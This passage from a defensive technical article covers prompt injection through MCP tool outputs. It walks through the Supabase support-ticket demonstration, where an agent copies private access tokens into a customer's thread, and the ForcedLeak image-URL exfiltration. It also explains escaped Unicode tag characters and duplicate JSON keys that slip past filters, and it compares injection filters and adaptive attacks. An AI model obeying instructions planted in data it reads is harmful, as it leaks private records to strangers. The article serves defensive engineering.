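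### Keeping strangers' text in its own fields

Arcjet sells protection for web applications, and its MCP server lets an agent look up requests to a customer's website. Whoever sends a request chooses its path and headers, so an attacker can get text to the agent by sending a request to the site. This can work even if the site refuses the request, because the agent may be investigating the refusal.

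Arcjet's *How we defend MCP tool outputs from prompt injection* warns against building a summary by inserting the path and header into a sentence, because the agent would then receive the attacker's words in a field that seems to come from Arcjet. The company cleans these values before storing them, but it doesn't consider encoding enough to prevent prompt injection.

Its rule is that trusted fields never contain untrusted text. The server builds summaries and recommendations only from fixed wording, counts and its own decisions, and puts the path, host and headers in an object called `untrustedData`. The output schema, which describes the result's fields to the client and the model, labels those values as attacker-controlled. The same design would suit the invoice:

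```json
{
  "decision": "needs_review",
  "summary": "The account number differs from the supplier record.",
  "untrustedData": {
    "invoice_number": "1047",
    "note": "Quote the invoice number when you pay."
  }
}
```

The firm's own software wrote the summary, so no supplier can change its wording. But the summary is vaguer because it can't include the account number or the supplier's name.

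Arcjet's examples also handle field names well. The sender of a web request can choose a header's name as well as its value, so using header names as JSON field names would let the sender create fields. The server in the examples instead stores the header's name as a value under the fixed name `headerName`.

### Documented behaviour and measured protection

| Design | Text it handles | What it does | Published tests |
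|---|---|---|---|
| Zscaler | values in tool results | removes characters and markup | 46, on sample strings and the route through the server |
| Zeph | tool names, descriptions and schema values | replaces the whole field on a match | dozens, on sample strings |
| Arcjet | request data in tool results | moves it to labelled fields | checks that hostile strings stay out of trusted fields |

These tests check whether the code works as its developers intended. They don't measure what an agent does with hostile text, so they don't show how much protection the designs provide.

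Arcjet's tests come closest to a useful guarantee. If no hostile string can reach a trusted field, ordinary software can safely act on the trusted fields without using a model. Arcjet doesn't claim that the `untrustedData` label makes a model safe. Web page tests by Khodayari and colleagues give some reason to expect that the label makes a model less likely to follow instructions in that data, because keeping the page structure helped some smaller models.

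### Why the filter has to run after the parser

JSON allows a writer to replace any character in a string with an escape, which is `\u` followed by four hexadecimal digits. Four digits go up only to FFFF, so the tag form of A, with the number E0041, needs two escapes. The calculation, in hexadecimal, is:

E0041 − 10000 = D0041

The program splits D0041 into its first ten bits, 340, and its last ten bits, 41. It then adds a fixed number to each:

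D800 + 340 = DB40

DC00 + 41 = DC41

The invoice's note could therefore end like this:

```json
{ "note": "Quote the invoice number when you pay.\udb40\udc41" }
```

JSON can represent the invisible tag character U+E0041 as the escaped surrogate pair `\uDB40\uDC41`. A filter that searches the raw text for the character misses it, because the file contains only backslashes, letters and digits at that point. The parser then decodes the pair into the invisible character, which reaches the model.

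Adding the escape to the search doesn't solve the problem, because its letters can be upper or lower case and any other character can be escaped too. For example, `\u003cb\u003e` decodes to `<b>`. Deleting escapes from raw text can also break the record. In JSON, `"\\udb40"` stands for a visible backslash followed by `udb40`, which a programming manual might contain. Deleting `\udb40` leaves `"\"`, where the backslash escapes the closing quotation mark and the string no longer ends there.

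A cleaner can create a tag letter by accident. If a zero-width space separates the two halves of the letter's surrogate pair, the parser can't combine them and may keep them as unpaired halves. If the cleaner then removes only the space and writes the halves as escapes, they end up side by side, and the next parser joins them. The cleaner should reject or remove unpaired halves.

MCP adds another layer of escaping, because a tool result often contains a JSON record as a string inside the message. The escape then appears as `\\udb40\\udc41`. After the first parse, it is still visible text, so a cleaner finds no invisible character. The application may parse the inner record later, which would produce the tag letter after cleaning has finished, so the cleaner has to parse the inner record too.

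### One name, two values

JSON also lets a record contain the same name twice:

```json
{
  "invoice_number": "1047",
  "account": "the supplier's usual account",
  "account": "a different account"
}
```

Bray's standard recommends unique names but doesn't require them, and says that software receiving duplicates behaves unpredictably. Many parsers keep the last value, some report an error, and some return both. ECMA-404, a second official definition of JSON, neither requires nor recommends unique names. Fótyék (2025) reported this difference in *RFC Errata* as a contradiction, but the editors rejected the report within a day.

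When a JSON object contained duplicate keys, the MySQL database used to keep the first value and discard the rest, until Hatlen (2017), in *Bug #86866 Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, asked for a change. Suppose the firm's checking program keeps the first value and its payment program keeps the last. The checking program compares the usual account with the firm's records and approves it, but the payment program sends the money to the other account. This happens even though neither program has a bug and no model is involved.

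Douglas Crockford, who popularised JSON, saw the security problem early. In *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013), he proposed that a parser should reject duplicate keys, and that a parser that accepts them must keep only the last. Rejection is better for an invoice, because a legitimate program has little reason to send two account numbers under the same key, and the firm can ask the supplier for a new file.

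The check for duplicate names has to compare decoded names, because `"account"` and `"\u0061ccount"` are the same name. It also has to run while the parser is reading the record, because many parsers return a structure that can hold only one value per name and so doesn't show duplicates.

### Putting the steps in order

Each of these problems fixes the place of one step:

1. *Parse.* Decode the escapes, so that later steps work on the characters that the model would receive.
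2. *Reject duplicate names.* Do this during parsing, before one of the values disappears.
3. *Walk the whole record.* Visit every string and every name, including those in nested records. If the record is nested too deeply, reject it instead of passing on the part that the program didn't reach.
4. *Normalise.* Unicode often has several ways to write the same character, and normalising picks one.
5. *Clean.* Remove unwanted characters and markup.
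6. *Write out once.* Build new JSON from the cleaned values, give every later program that version, and keep the original away from the agent.

Normalising comes before filtering because it can produce characters that the filter is meant to catch. An old Greek accent, U+1FEF, turns into a backtick even under NFC, the mildest common form of normalising. Three in a row become a code fence, which the filter would miss if it ran first.

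The stronger form, NFKC, also converts wide Asian-style brackets to ordinary ones, which helps find disguised tags. But it changes "1½ hours" to "11⁄2 hours" and "m²" to "m2", so it is too destructive for an invoice. A developer can search an NFKC copy for tags and keep the NFC text. The documentation for ExMCP, an MCP library, describes the library's NFC step as incomplete protection, because similar-looking letters from different alphabets remain separate characters.

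In Python, the whole sequence is short:

```python
import json
import unicodedata

REMOVE = {"Cc", "Cf", "Co", "Cn", "Cs"}   # control, format, private,

# unassigned, unpaired halves

def clean(text):
    text = unicodedata.normalize("NFC", text)
    return "".join(c for c in text
                   if c in "\n\t" or unicodedata.category(c) not in REMOVE)

def walk(value):
    if isinstance(value, str):
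        return clean(value)
    if isinstance(value, list):
        return [walk(item) for item in value]
    return value

def build(pairs):
    record = {}
    for name, value in pairs:
        name = clean(name)
        if name in record:
            raise ValueError("duplicate name")
        record[name] = walk(value)
    return record

record = walk(json.loads(raw, object_pairs_hook=build))
for_model = json.dumps(record, ensure_ascii=False)
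```

As Python parses the JSON, it passes `build` all of each object's name/value pairs, including any with duplicate names. The function cleans each name before it looks for duplicates, because cleaning can create them. For example, "account" and "account" with a zero-width space at the end are different names until cleaning removes the space.

This example removes characters but not markup, and it doesn't parse a record stored inside a string. It also doesn't catch a false bank account number written in ordinary characters, which can appear in a record where every field has a permitted name and the right type.

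### What blunt removal damages

Many of the characters that these cleaners remove have honest uses:

| What a cleaner removes | Honest use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width joiner | combining emoji | a woman scientist becomes a woman and a microscope |
| Zero-width joiner | Sinhala and other Indic scripts | the word "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" is misspelt in Sinhala |
| Zero-width non-joiner | Persian | the two parts of *mi-khaham* ("I want") run together |
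| Direction marks | Arabic or Hebrew mixed with numbers or English | punctuation or numbers can appear in the wrong place |
| Tag characters | the flag of Scotland | a plain black flag |
| Unassigned characters | emoji newer than the cleaner's software | the emoji disappears |
| Anything that looks like an HTML tag | source code | `List<String>` becomes `List` |
| Anything that looks like an HTML tag | contact details | `Anna Weber <anna@paper.example>` loses the address |

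Zscaler's first stage would cause all the damage in the first six rows, and its second stage should cause the rest. That damage may be acceptable in descriptions of firewall rules. But an agent that edits a Persian website or reviews Java code would receive text with errors that the author didn't make, and might try to correct them.

Narrower rules can avoid much of this. A cleaner can keep a single joiner between two emoji, or between two letters of a script that uses joiners, and remove all others. It can keep tag characters only in the three known flags. Direction marks mostly affect how text looks on a screen, so a cleaner can remove them from the model's copy with little loss, as long as they stay in the copy people read.

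It is hard to choose which characters to remove. Zeph's list includes some invisible Korean and Khmer characters that Unicode doesn't class as format characters, so the Python example would miss them. Neither the list nor the example covers general variation selectors, which choose between two forms of a character, such as a black heart and a red one. There are 256 of them, one for each possible byte, so a long run of them could hide a message. Rehberger's test used tag characters, so it doesn't show whether a model would read such a message. Keeping at most one selector after a visible character would preserve the red heart and remove the rest of a long run.

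Replacing a character is sometimes safer than deleting it. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, includes a function that deletes invisible characters but replaces other control characters with a space. Replacing them stops a malicious string from starting a fake line in a log or prompt, and the space keeps the words on either side apart.

Developers need to decide for each field whether to remove markup. An invoice number never needs HTML, but a field in a publishing system may be entirely HTML, and an agent can't repair a broken link if the links have been removed. The developer can leave the markup in such a field and restrict the tools that the agent can use while reading it. The page that displays the result still needs a sanitiser such as DOMPurify.

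Damage becomes permanent if the agent saves the cleaned text over the original. Coding agents also tend to edit a file by quoting the exact passage to replace, and a passage that has lost a character no longer matches the file. It is safer to keep the original where the agent can't access it and have ordinary software apply each small change, so that correcting one Persian sentence doesn't remove the joiners from all the others.

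## A support ticket in a database: instructions that look like ordinary data

A support ticket can pass every JSON cleaning step and still redirect an agent. Its characters are ordinary, the record is valid, and the text is in the field where customers normally write. In 2025, researchers at the company General Analysis demonstrated this with a ticket that could lead a developer's agent to copy private records into a thread the customer could read.

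### From the ticket to the token table

Supabase hosts databases for app developers, and its MCP server lets an agent query and change them. The demonstration used a customer support system built on such a database. Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks* explains that each ticket belongs to a user's account, and that row-level security, a set of rules inside the database, normally controls which rows an account can read.

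Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the researchers' description of the attack:

1. *The customer writes.* The ticket contains a request addressed to the developer's AI assistant. It asks the assistant to read a private table of access tokens, which work like passwords for other services, and to post the contents in the same ticket.
2. *The developer asks a routine question.* The developer tells the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets.
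3. *The agent reads the ticket.* It connects to the database as `service_role`, an account that row-level security doesn't restrict.
4. *The agent follows the request.* It reads the token table and adds a new message to the thread.
5. *The customer opens the ticket.* The database shows the tokens because the thread belongs to that customer.

Supabase disputed part of this description. Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, but accepts that the server can run with higher privileges and did so here. Both descriptions can be right. The rules stayed on, but they didn't protect the tokens because the agent used an account that was exempt from them.

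Supabase wrote in September 2025 that nobody had reported a customer's data leaking through MCP. Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP* calls the demonstration a simulated attack, though the Weights & Biases retelling makes it sound like a break-in at a real support desk. Neither Willison nor Supabase gives a success rate for the attack.

Security researchers found a similar weakness in Salesforce's AgentForce. In the ForcedLeak attack, which Willison describes, a stranger put instructions in a web form that created a sales record. When an employee later asked the agent about that record, the agent followed the instructions and put customers' email addresses into an image URL. Displaying the image would send the addresses to an outside server.

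### Why format cleaning has nothing to remove

Here is a harmless ticket with a stapler sentence where the hostile request would be:

```json
{
  "ticket_id": 5312,
  "opened": "2025-06-30",
  "priority": "high",
  "customer_name": "Anna Weber",
  "message": "My invoice shows the wrong total. The stapler is in drawer 1."
}
```

A sanitiser that removes invisible characters and markup would leave this record unchanged. Comparing the stored text with the displayed text exposes white letters in a PDF, but it wouldn't help here because a support worker would see the whole message.

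As with the invoice, grammar doesn't distinguish a legitimate request from a malicious one. "Please add my latest invoice to this ticket" has the same form as a request for the token table. The database has rules about who may read which data, but the wording of a request doesn't show them.

### Five fields and a schema

A schema lists the fields that a record may have and the values that each field may take. A program can check the ticket against this one before the agent sees it:

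```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "ticket_id": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 999999 },
    "opened": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$",
      "maxLength": 10
    },
    "priority": { "enum": ["low", "normal", "high"] },
    "customer_name": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 60 },
    "message": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 2000 }
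  },
  "required": ["ticket_id", "opened", "priority", "customer_name", "message"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The fields differ a great deal in how much they let a stranger write:

| Field | What the schema allows | Room for an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| `ticket_id` | a whole number up to 999,999 | none |
| `opened` | eight digits and two hyphens | none |
| `priority` | one of three words | none |
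| `customer_name` | 60 characters | the stapler sentence twice |
| `message` | 2,000 characters | the stapler sentence 71 times |

Small mistakes in a schema can undo much of this. Without the `^` and `$`, the date pattern would accept any string that contains a date. JSON Schema also has a `date` format, but many validators ignore it unless the developer turns it on. Without the last line of the schema, a sentence could arrive as the name of an extra field.

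Error messages can also expose an agent to instructions. If someone puts the stapler sentence in the priority field, a typical validator rejects the record but quotes the sentence in its error message, where an agent can read it. The program should report only which field failed.

Stricter rules for the name field don't work very well. A rule that allows only two words would reject many Spanish and Arabic names, and two words may be enough for a short command. It would be safer to give the agent a customer number and let the application fill in the name when it displays the answer, but the message can't be replaced in this way.

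A value can be valid but untrue, like the false bank account in the invoice. For example, a customer can mark a trivial complaint as high priority.

### Returning only the fields a task needs

The developer in the demonstration wanted a list of tickets. For the five-field version, this query would have been enough:

```sql
SELECT ticket_id, opened, priority
FROM support_tickets
ORDER BY opened DESC
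LIMIT 20;
```

The agent would never have received the customer's text. Withholding the text is more reliable than trying to recognise a hostile sentence, because the program doesn't have to classify what the customer wrote. But it only helps with questions that the three fields can answer. If the developer asks what customers are complaining about, the agent needs the messages.

Developers can't always write the query in advance, since an agent chooses its tools as it works. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) have a language model choose the fields instead. Before each tool call, the model lists the expected data, its format and its limits, such as an age from 0 to 120. After the call, a model extracts the matching data, and the agent sees only that.

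Long text goes to a second module, because an agent needs the whole of an email to summarise it. The module shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the module either rejects the text or asks the model to delete the part that prompted the call. This might well catch the request for the tokens, but it might also delete a customer's honest request for a copy of an invoice.

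Yu and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks in which some tool results contain injected instructions. The strongest of their three attacks succeeded 22% to 30% of the time against three undefended open-weight models. With both modules in place, it succeeded at most 0.53% of the time.

With no attack present, the model qwen3-32b completed 81 of the 97 tasks without the defence but only 44 or 36 with it, depending on which module ran first. A security team might accept that drop for a few sensitive tasks, but is unlikely to accept it for a general assistant.

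Field selection alone did less damage. When the parser could see the whole conversation, qwen3-32b completed 70 tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.69% of the time on average. That average includes runs without attacks, so the rate over the three attacks is about 0.9%, compared with almost 14% for the undefended model. But the same setting cut llama-3.1-70b's completed tasks from 48 to 25, and it seems that a weaker model loses track of what it should extract.

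This method checks formats by prompting a model, so the model reads the hostile text during the check. The main experiments used three fixed attack wordings, so they don't show how the parser would handle a ticket written to fool it. Where the developer knows what a tool will output, ordinary code can enforce the same formats, and instructions in a ticket can't override the check.

Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their defence doesn't stop false data. In their example, an agent looks up a doctor's email address to send a payment and finds an attacker's address instead. The address has the right format, and the agent calls only the tool that the user wanted.

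### Filters that delete instructions and keep the rest

If the agent needs the message, the developer can try to remove the hostile instruction and keep the complaint. Three designs from 2025 do this in different ways.

In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to label whether each token is part of an instruction to an AI system. A program then deletes the tokens labelled as instructions. The filter should keep requests to people, such as "Please send me a corrected invoice", and remove the request to the developer's assistant. The model can label text but can't follow instructions, so it is hard to control through text in a ticket, though it can still make mistakes.

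DataFilter uses a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, and gives it both the user's task and the data. The model then copies out the data without the injected instructions. The task helps the model distinguish injected instructions from legitimate ones in data such as a to-do list, which consists of mostly harmless commands. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* reports that an early version that wasn't given the task stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but did so by removing harmless commands too.

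DataFilter parses a JSON record, filters each field name and value separately, and rebuilds the record. Filtering the whole record as one text sometimes produced broken JSON. Zscaler's cleaner, by contrast, does not change field names. Filtering fields separately has a weakness, though, because an instruction split between two fields might look harmless in each.

Since the model writes the text out again, it can also add to it. Early versions of DataFilter sometimes deleted an injection and then generated a made-up continuation, and the researchers had to train the model to stop doing this. A filter should only delete, so a developer can use ordinary code to check that every character in the output appears in the original, in the same order.

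*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an off-the-shelf language model, with no extra training, to detect and quote any injection in the data. A program then deletes the quoted words from the original. Because models often get the spaces or punctuation slightly wrong, the program allows any characters between the words. This could also delete part of a customer's complaint. If the quotation and an earlier sentence both start with "please", the deletion may begin at the earlier sentence.

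All of these teams used AgentDojo. The arrows in the table show the change from no defence to the defence:

| Defence and agent's model | Success of fixed attacks | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| CommandSans, later version, GPT-4o | 34.7% → 3.5% | 69.1% → 77.3% |
| DataFilter, GPT-4o | up to 42.5% → at most 1.2% | 81.4% → 79.4% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-4.1 | 54.5% → 0.0% | 81.4% → 72.2%, in DataFilter's test with GPT-4o |
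| Parsing and tool check, qwen3-32b | 29.8% → 0.1% or less | 83.5% → 45.4% or 37.1% |

The table can't be used to rank the defences. PromptArmor counted an attack as successful if any of four wordings worked, which raises the attack success rate without a defence. Undefended GPT-4o completed 69.1% of tasks in one laboratory and 81.4% in another, so a difference of a few points between filters means little. GPT-4o completed eight more tasks with CommandSans, which is too few to show that it performs better with the defence.

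Das and colleagues also tested a detector that stops the agent whenever it flags a possible injection. No attack succeeded, but the share of tasks GPT-4o completed fell from 69.1% to 7.2%, which is too low for a support desk to keep the detector on.

CommandSans did less well on some material that resembles database records. In another benchmark, its first version cut the success rate of attacks hidden in emails from 68.5% to 5.5%, and of those hidden in tables from 63% to 11%. With the later version, which did better on AgentDojo, the rate for tables was still 45%. Neither version helped much with questions about code, where Das and colleagues found that the filter removed the malicious instruction but left the malicious code that came with it.

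A filter for instructions also works only if the attacker's text looks like an instruction. *PARSE* (2026) points out that nobody had tested this kind of tagging on attacks written to read like normal professional text. It also hypothesises that a general tagger might delete honest legal or financial wording, such as "the tenant shall". CommandSans is meant to keep such wording when it addresses people.

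### What happened when attackers could adapt

Das and colleagues invited expert attackers to beat the first version of the CommandSans filter in an email agent. The attackers could read the source code and see exactly which words the filter removed, but they didn't have the trained model. About 34% of attacks worked without the filter and 2.8% worked with it.

The successful attempts used two strategies. One disguised words so that the labelling model missed them. Das and colleagues report that retraining the filter on disrupted text stopped all of these attacks, but this is hard to reconcile with their results, in which 1.7% of submissions (about six of 360) still succeeded. The other strategy, which worked once, presented the instruction as a rule from a third party. The researchers accept this as a limit of any defence that looks for instructions.

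DataFilter also resisted attacks written by people. At most 1% of the messages that its developers addressed to the filter itself got through. But an automated attack, in which a strong language model repeatedly rewrote the injection with knowledge of the defence, succeeded 83% of the time. Some of the successful injections were disguised as a necessary step in the user's task, which is the kind of text a filter has to keep.

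Shi and colleagues report that only 0.34% of adaptive attacks succeeded against PromptArmor, while the DataFilter team measured 93%, but the two teams used very different attacks. Shi and colleagues used a program that varies attack templates. The best templates it found against PromptArmor worked only 37% of the time even on an undefended agent, compared with 70% for templates it had developed without the filter. The DataFilter team used a stronger method, which succeeded every time against an undefended agent. They also had to rebuild PromptArmor because its code wasn't public, and they changed its prompt.

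The 0.34% therefore reflects the limits of that search program more than the best an attacker could do. The 93% is closer to a worst case, since few customers know which filter a support desk uses or can run thousands of trial tickets through it. A real attacker's result would probably fall between the two, and the firm has no good way to know where.

Customers can file more than one ticket, however. If each ticket had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, 100 tickets would give a chance of about 63% that at least one did:

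1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts aren't independent, and resending the same failed text may achieve nothing. But an attacker can change the wording each time. A limit on tickets per account, which most support desks want anyway, makes repeated attempts harder.

### Have models outgrown hidden prompts?

These filters would not matter if models ignored instructions in data. In *Hidden prompt injection*, a Search Engine Land article for marketers, Myriam Jessier argues that models now treat hidden commands as ordinary words. She gave ChatGPT and Perplexity a web page with a hidden instruction to ignore everything else and print "cabbage" five million times. The instruction had no effect on their summaries.

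That test covers one page and two products. The instruction used the best-known phrase in the field and asked for something absurd, and Jessier thinks the phrase probably made it easy to spot. We can learn little from the test about an agent with access to a database.

Phrases like "ignore the previous instructions" have lost much of their effect. In the DataFilter tests, undefended GPT-4o followed only 3.2% of injected instructions that began this way, but 42.2% when the same kind of request looked like an important message for the assistant. Putting markers around the data and telling the model to ignore any instructions inside them only reduced the second figure to 32.1%.

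Success rates also vary by model. When Das and colleagues used much the same attack on three undefended models, it succeeded 34.7% of the time with GPT-4o, 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two newer models did better, so resistance seems to have improved. All three are old by late 2026 standards, though, so their rates are a poor guide to how a current model will behave.

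More recent results don't support a general claim that the problem has gone away. Most models in ICML's 2026 trials usually followed a harmless hidden instruction. In the tests with altered fonts, GPT-5.4 resisted the instructions, while Gemini 3 Flash often followed them. Whether an instruction succeeds depends on the model, the wording and the action requested.

Search Engine Land credits models with some protection that comes from separate software around them, including filters that scan for known phrases. A developer who calls a model directly may not get that software. One filter the article mentions, Meta's PromptGuard, did poorly on CrackedPDFs.

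Before relying on a model's own resistance to injection, a developer can look for test results in its system card, the report that a laboratory publishes with a new model. A low attack success rate is reassuring only if the attackers could adapt, had many attempts, and faced an agent with similar tools. The developer can also file a test ticket containing an instruction to end the answer with the word "stapler". If the assistant adds the word, it is following instructions in tickets, though an assistant that ignores this instruction may still follow a better-written one.

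### Limiting what the agent can read and change

To protect its agents, Supabase had also wrapped query results in warnings and experimented with models that look for dangerous content. It concluded that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it" and now relies more on limiting access.

Supabase's simplest advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning the live records of real customers. The attack would have leaked nothing of value from a test copy with invented tokens. But Supabase admits that many people who build apps alone have only the live database, and a developer who wants to answer current support tickets needs access to live data.

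Read-only mode would also have stopped the demonstration as described. According to Supabase's documentation for the server, this mode runs queries as a database user that can't write, and disables the other tools that make changes. The agent could still have read the tokens, but it couldn't have posted them in the ticket. Willison sees this as removing one of the three things such an attack needs: private data, a stranger's text, and a way to send data out.

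Data may still get out in other ways, though. The agent in ForcedLeak didn't need to write to a database, because the image in its answer could carry the data. A developer may also have connected a second tool that sends email. Even in read-only mode, Willison considered the risk enormous, and Supabase still calls prompt injection the main concern.

So it helps to keep the tokens out of reach as well. In Postgres, the database system that Supabase uses, the developer can create an account that sees only the ticket list:

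```sql
CREATE VIEW ticket_list AS
  SELECT ticket_id, opened, priority FROM support_tickets;

CREATE ROLE ticket_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON ticket_list TO ticket_reader;
```

An agent that connects as `ticket_reader` can't query the token table, whatever instructions a ticket contains. The developer should also check the database's functions, because Postgres lets every account run them by default and some run with their owner's privileges. Tansive's example separates the data differently, by preventing the role that can read tokens from reading customers' text.

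If the agent has to read messages and reply to them, it can work on one ticket at a time with that customer's own permissions. This applies the National Cyber Security Centre's rule about dropping a model's privileges. Row-level security then becomes useful again. The agent could still follow instructions in the ticket to post data, but it could only find data that the customer was already allowed to see.

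Manual approval gives the developer another chance to stop the attack. A developer who asks for a list of tickets and sees a query for access tokens has good reason to refuse it. Supabase recommends keeping approval on, but expects users to tire of it and warns that part of a request may be off the screen. Approval works better when the agent rarely asks for it, for example only before it writes something or opens a table it hasn't used before.

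Questions about many customers at once need a different arrangement. Supabase points to CaMeL, a design that keeps the model reading untrusted text apart from the model that decides what to do. For support tickets, a simple version could work like this:

1. A model with no tools reads one message and chooses a category from a fixed list, such as billing, login or fault.
2. Ordinary code checks that the answer is on the list and discards anything else.
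3. The developer's agent receives the ticket numbers and categories, and counts or sorts them.

An attacker can still get a ticket into the wrong category, but can't pass a sentence to the agent that has the tools. The drawback is that the agent can only answer questions that the categories cover. CaMeL is more flexible but takes more work to build, and Das and colleagues cite figures of 67% to 77% for the share of tasks it completes securely. When the developer wants to know exactly what a customer wrote, the application can display the original message as plain text without sending it through the agent.
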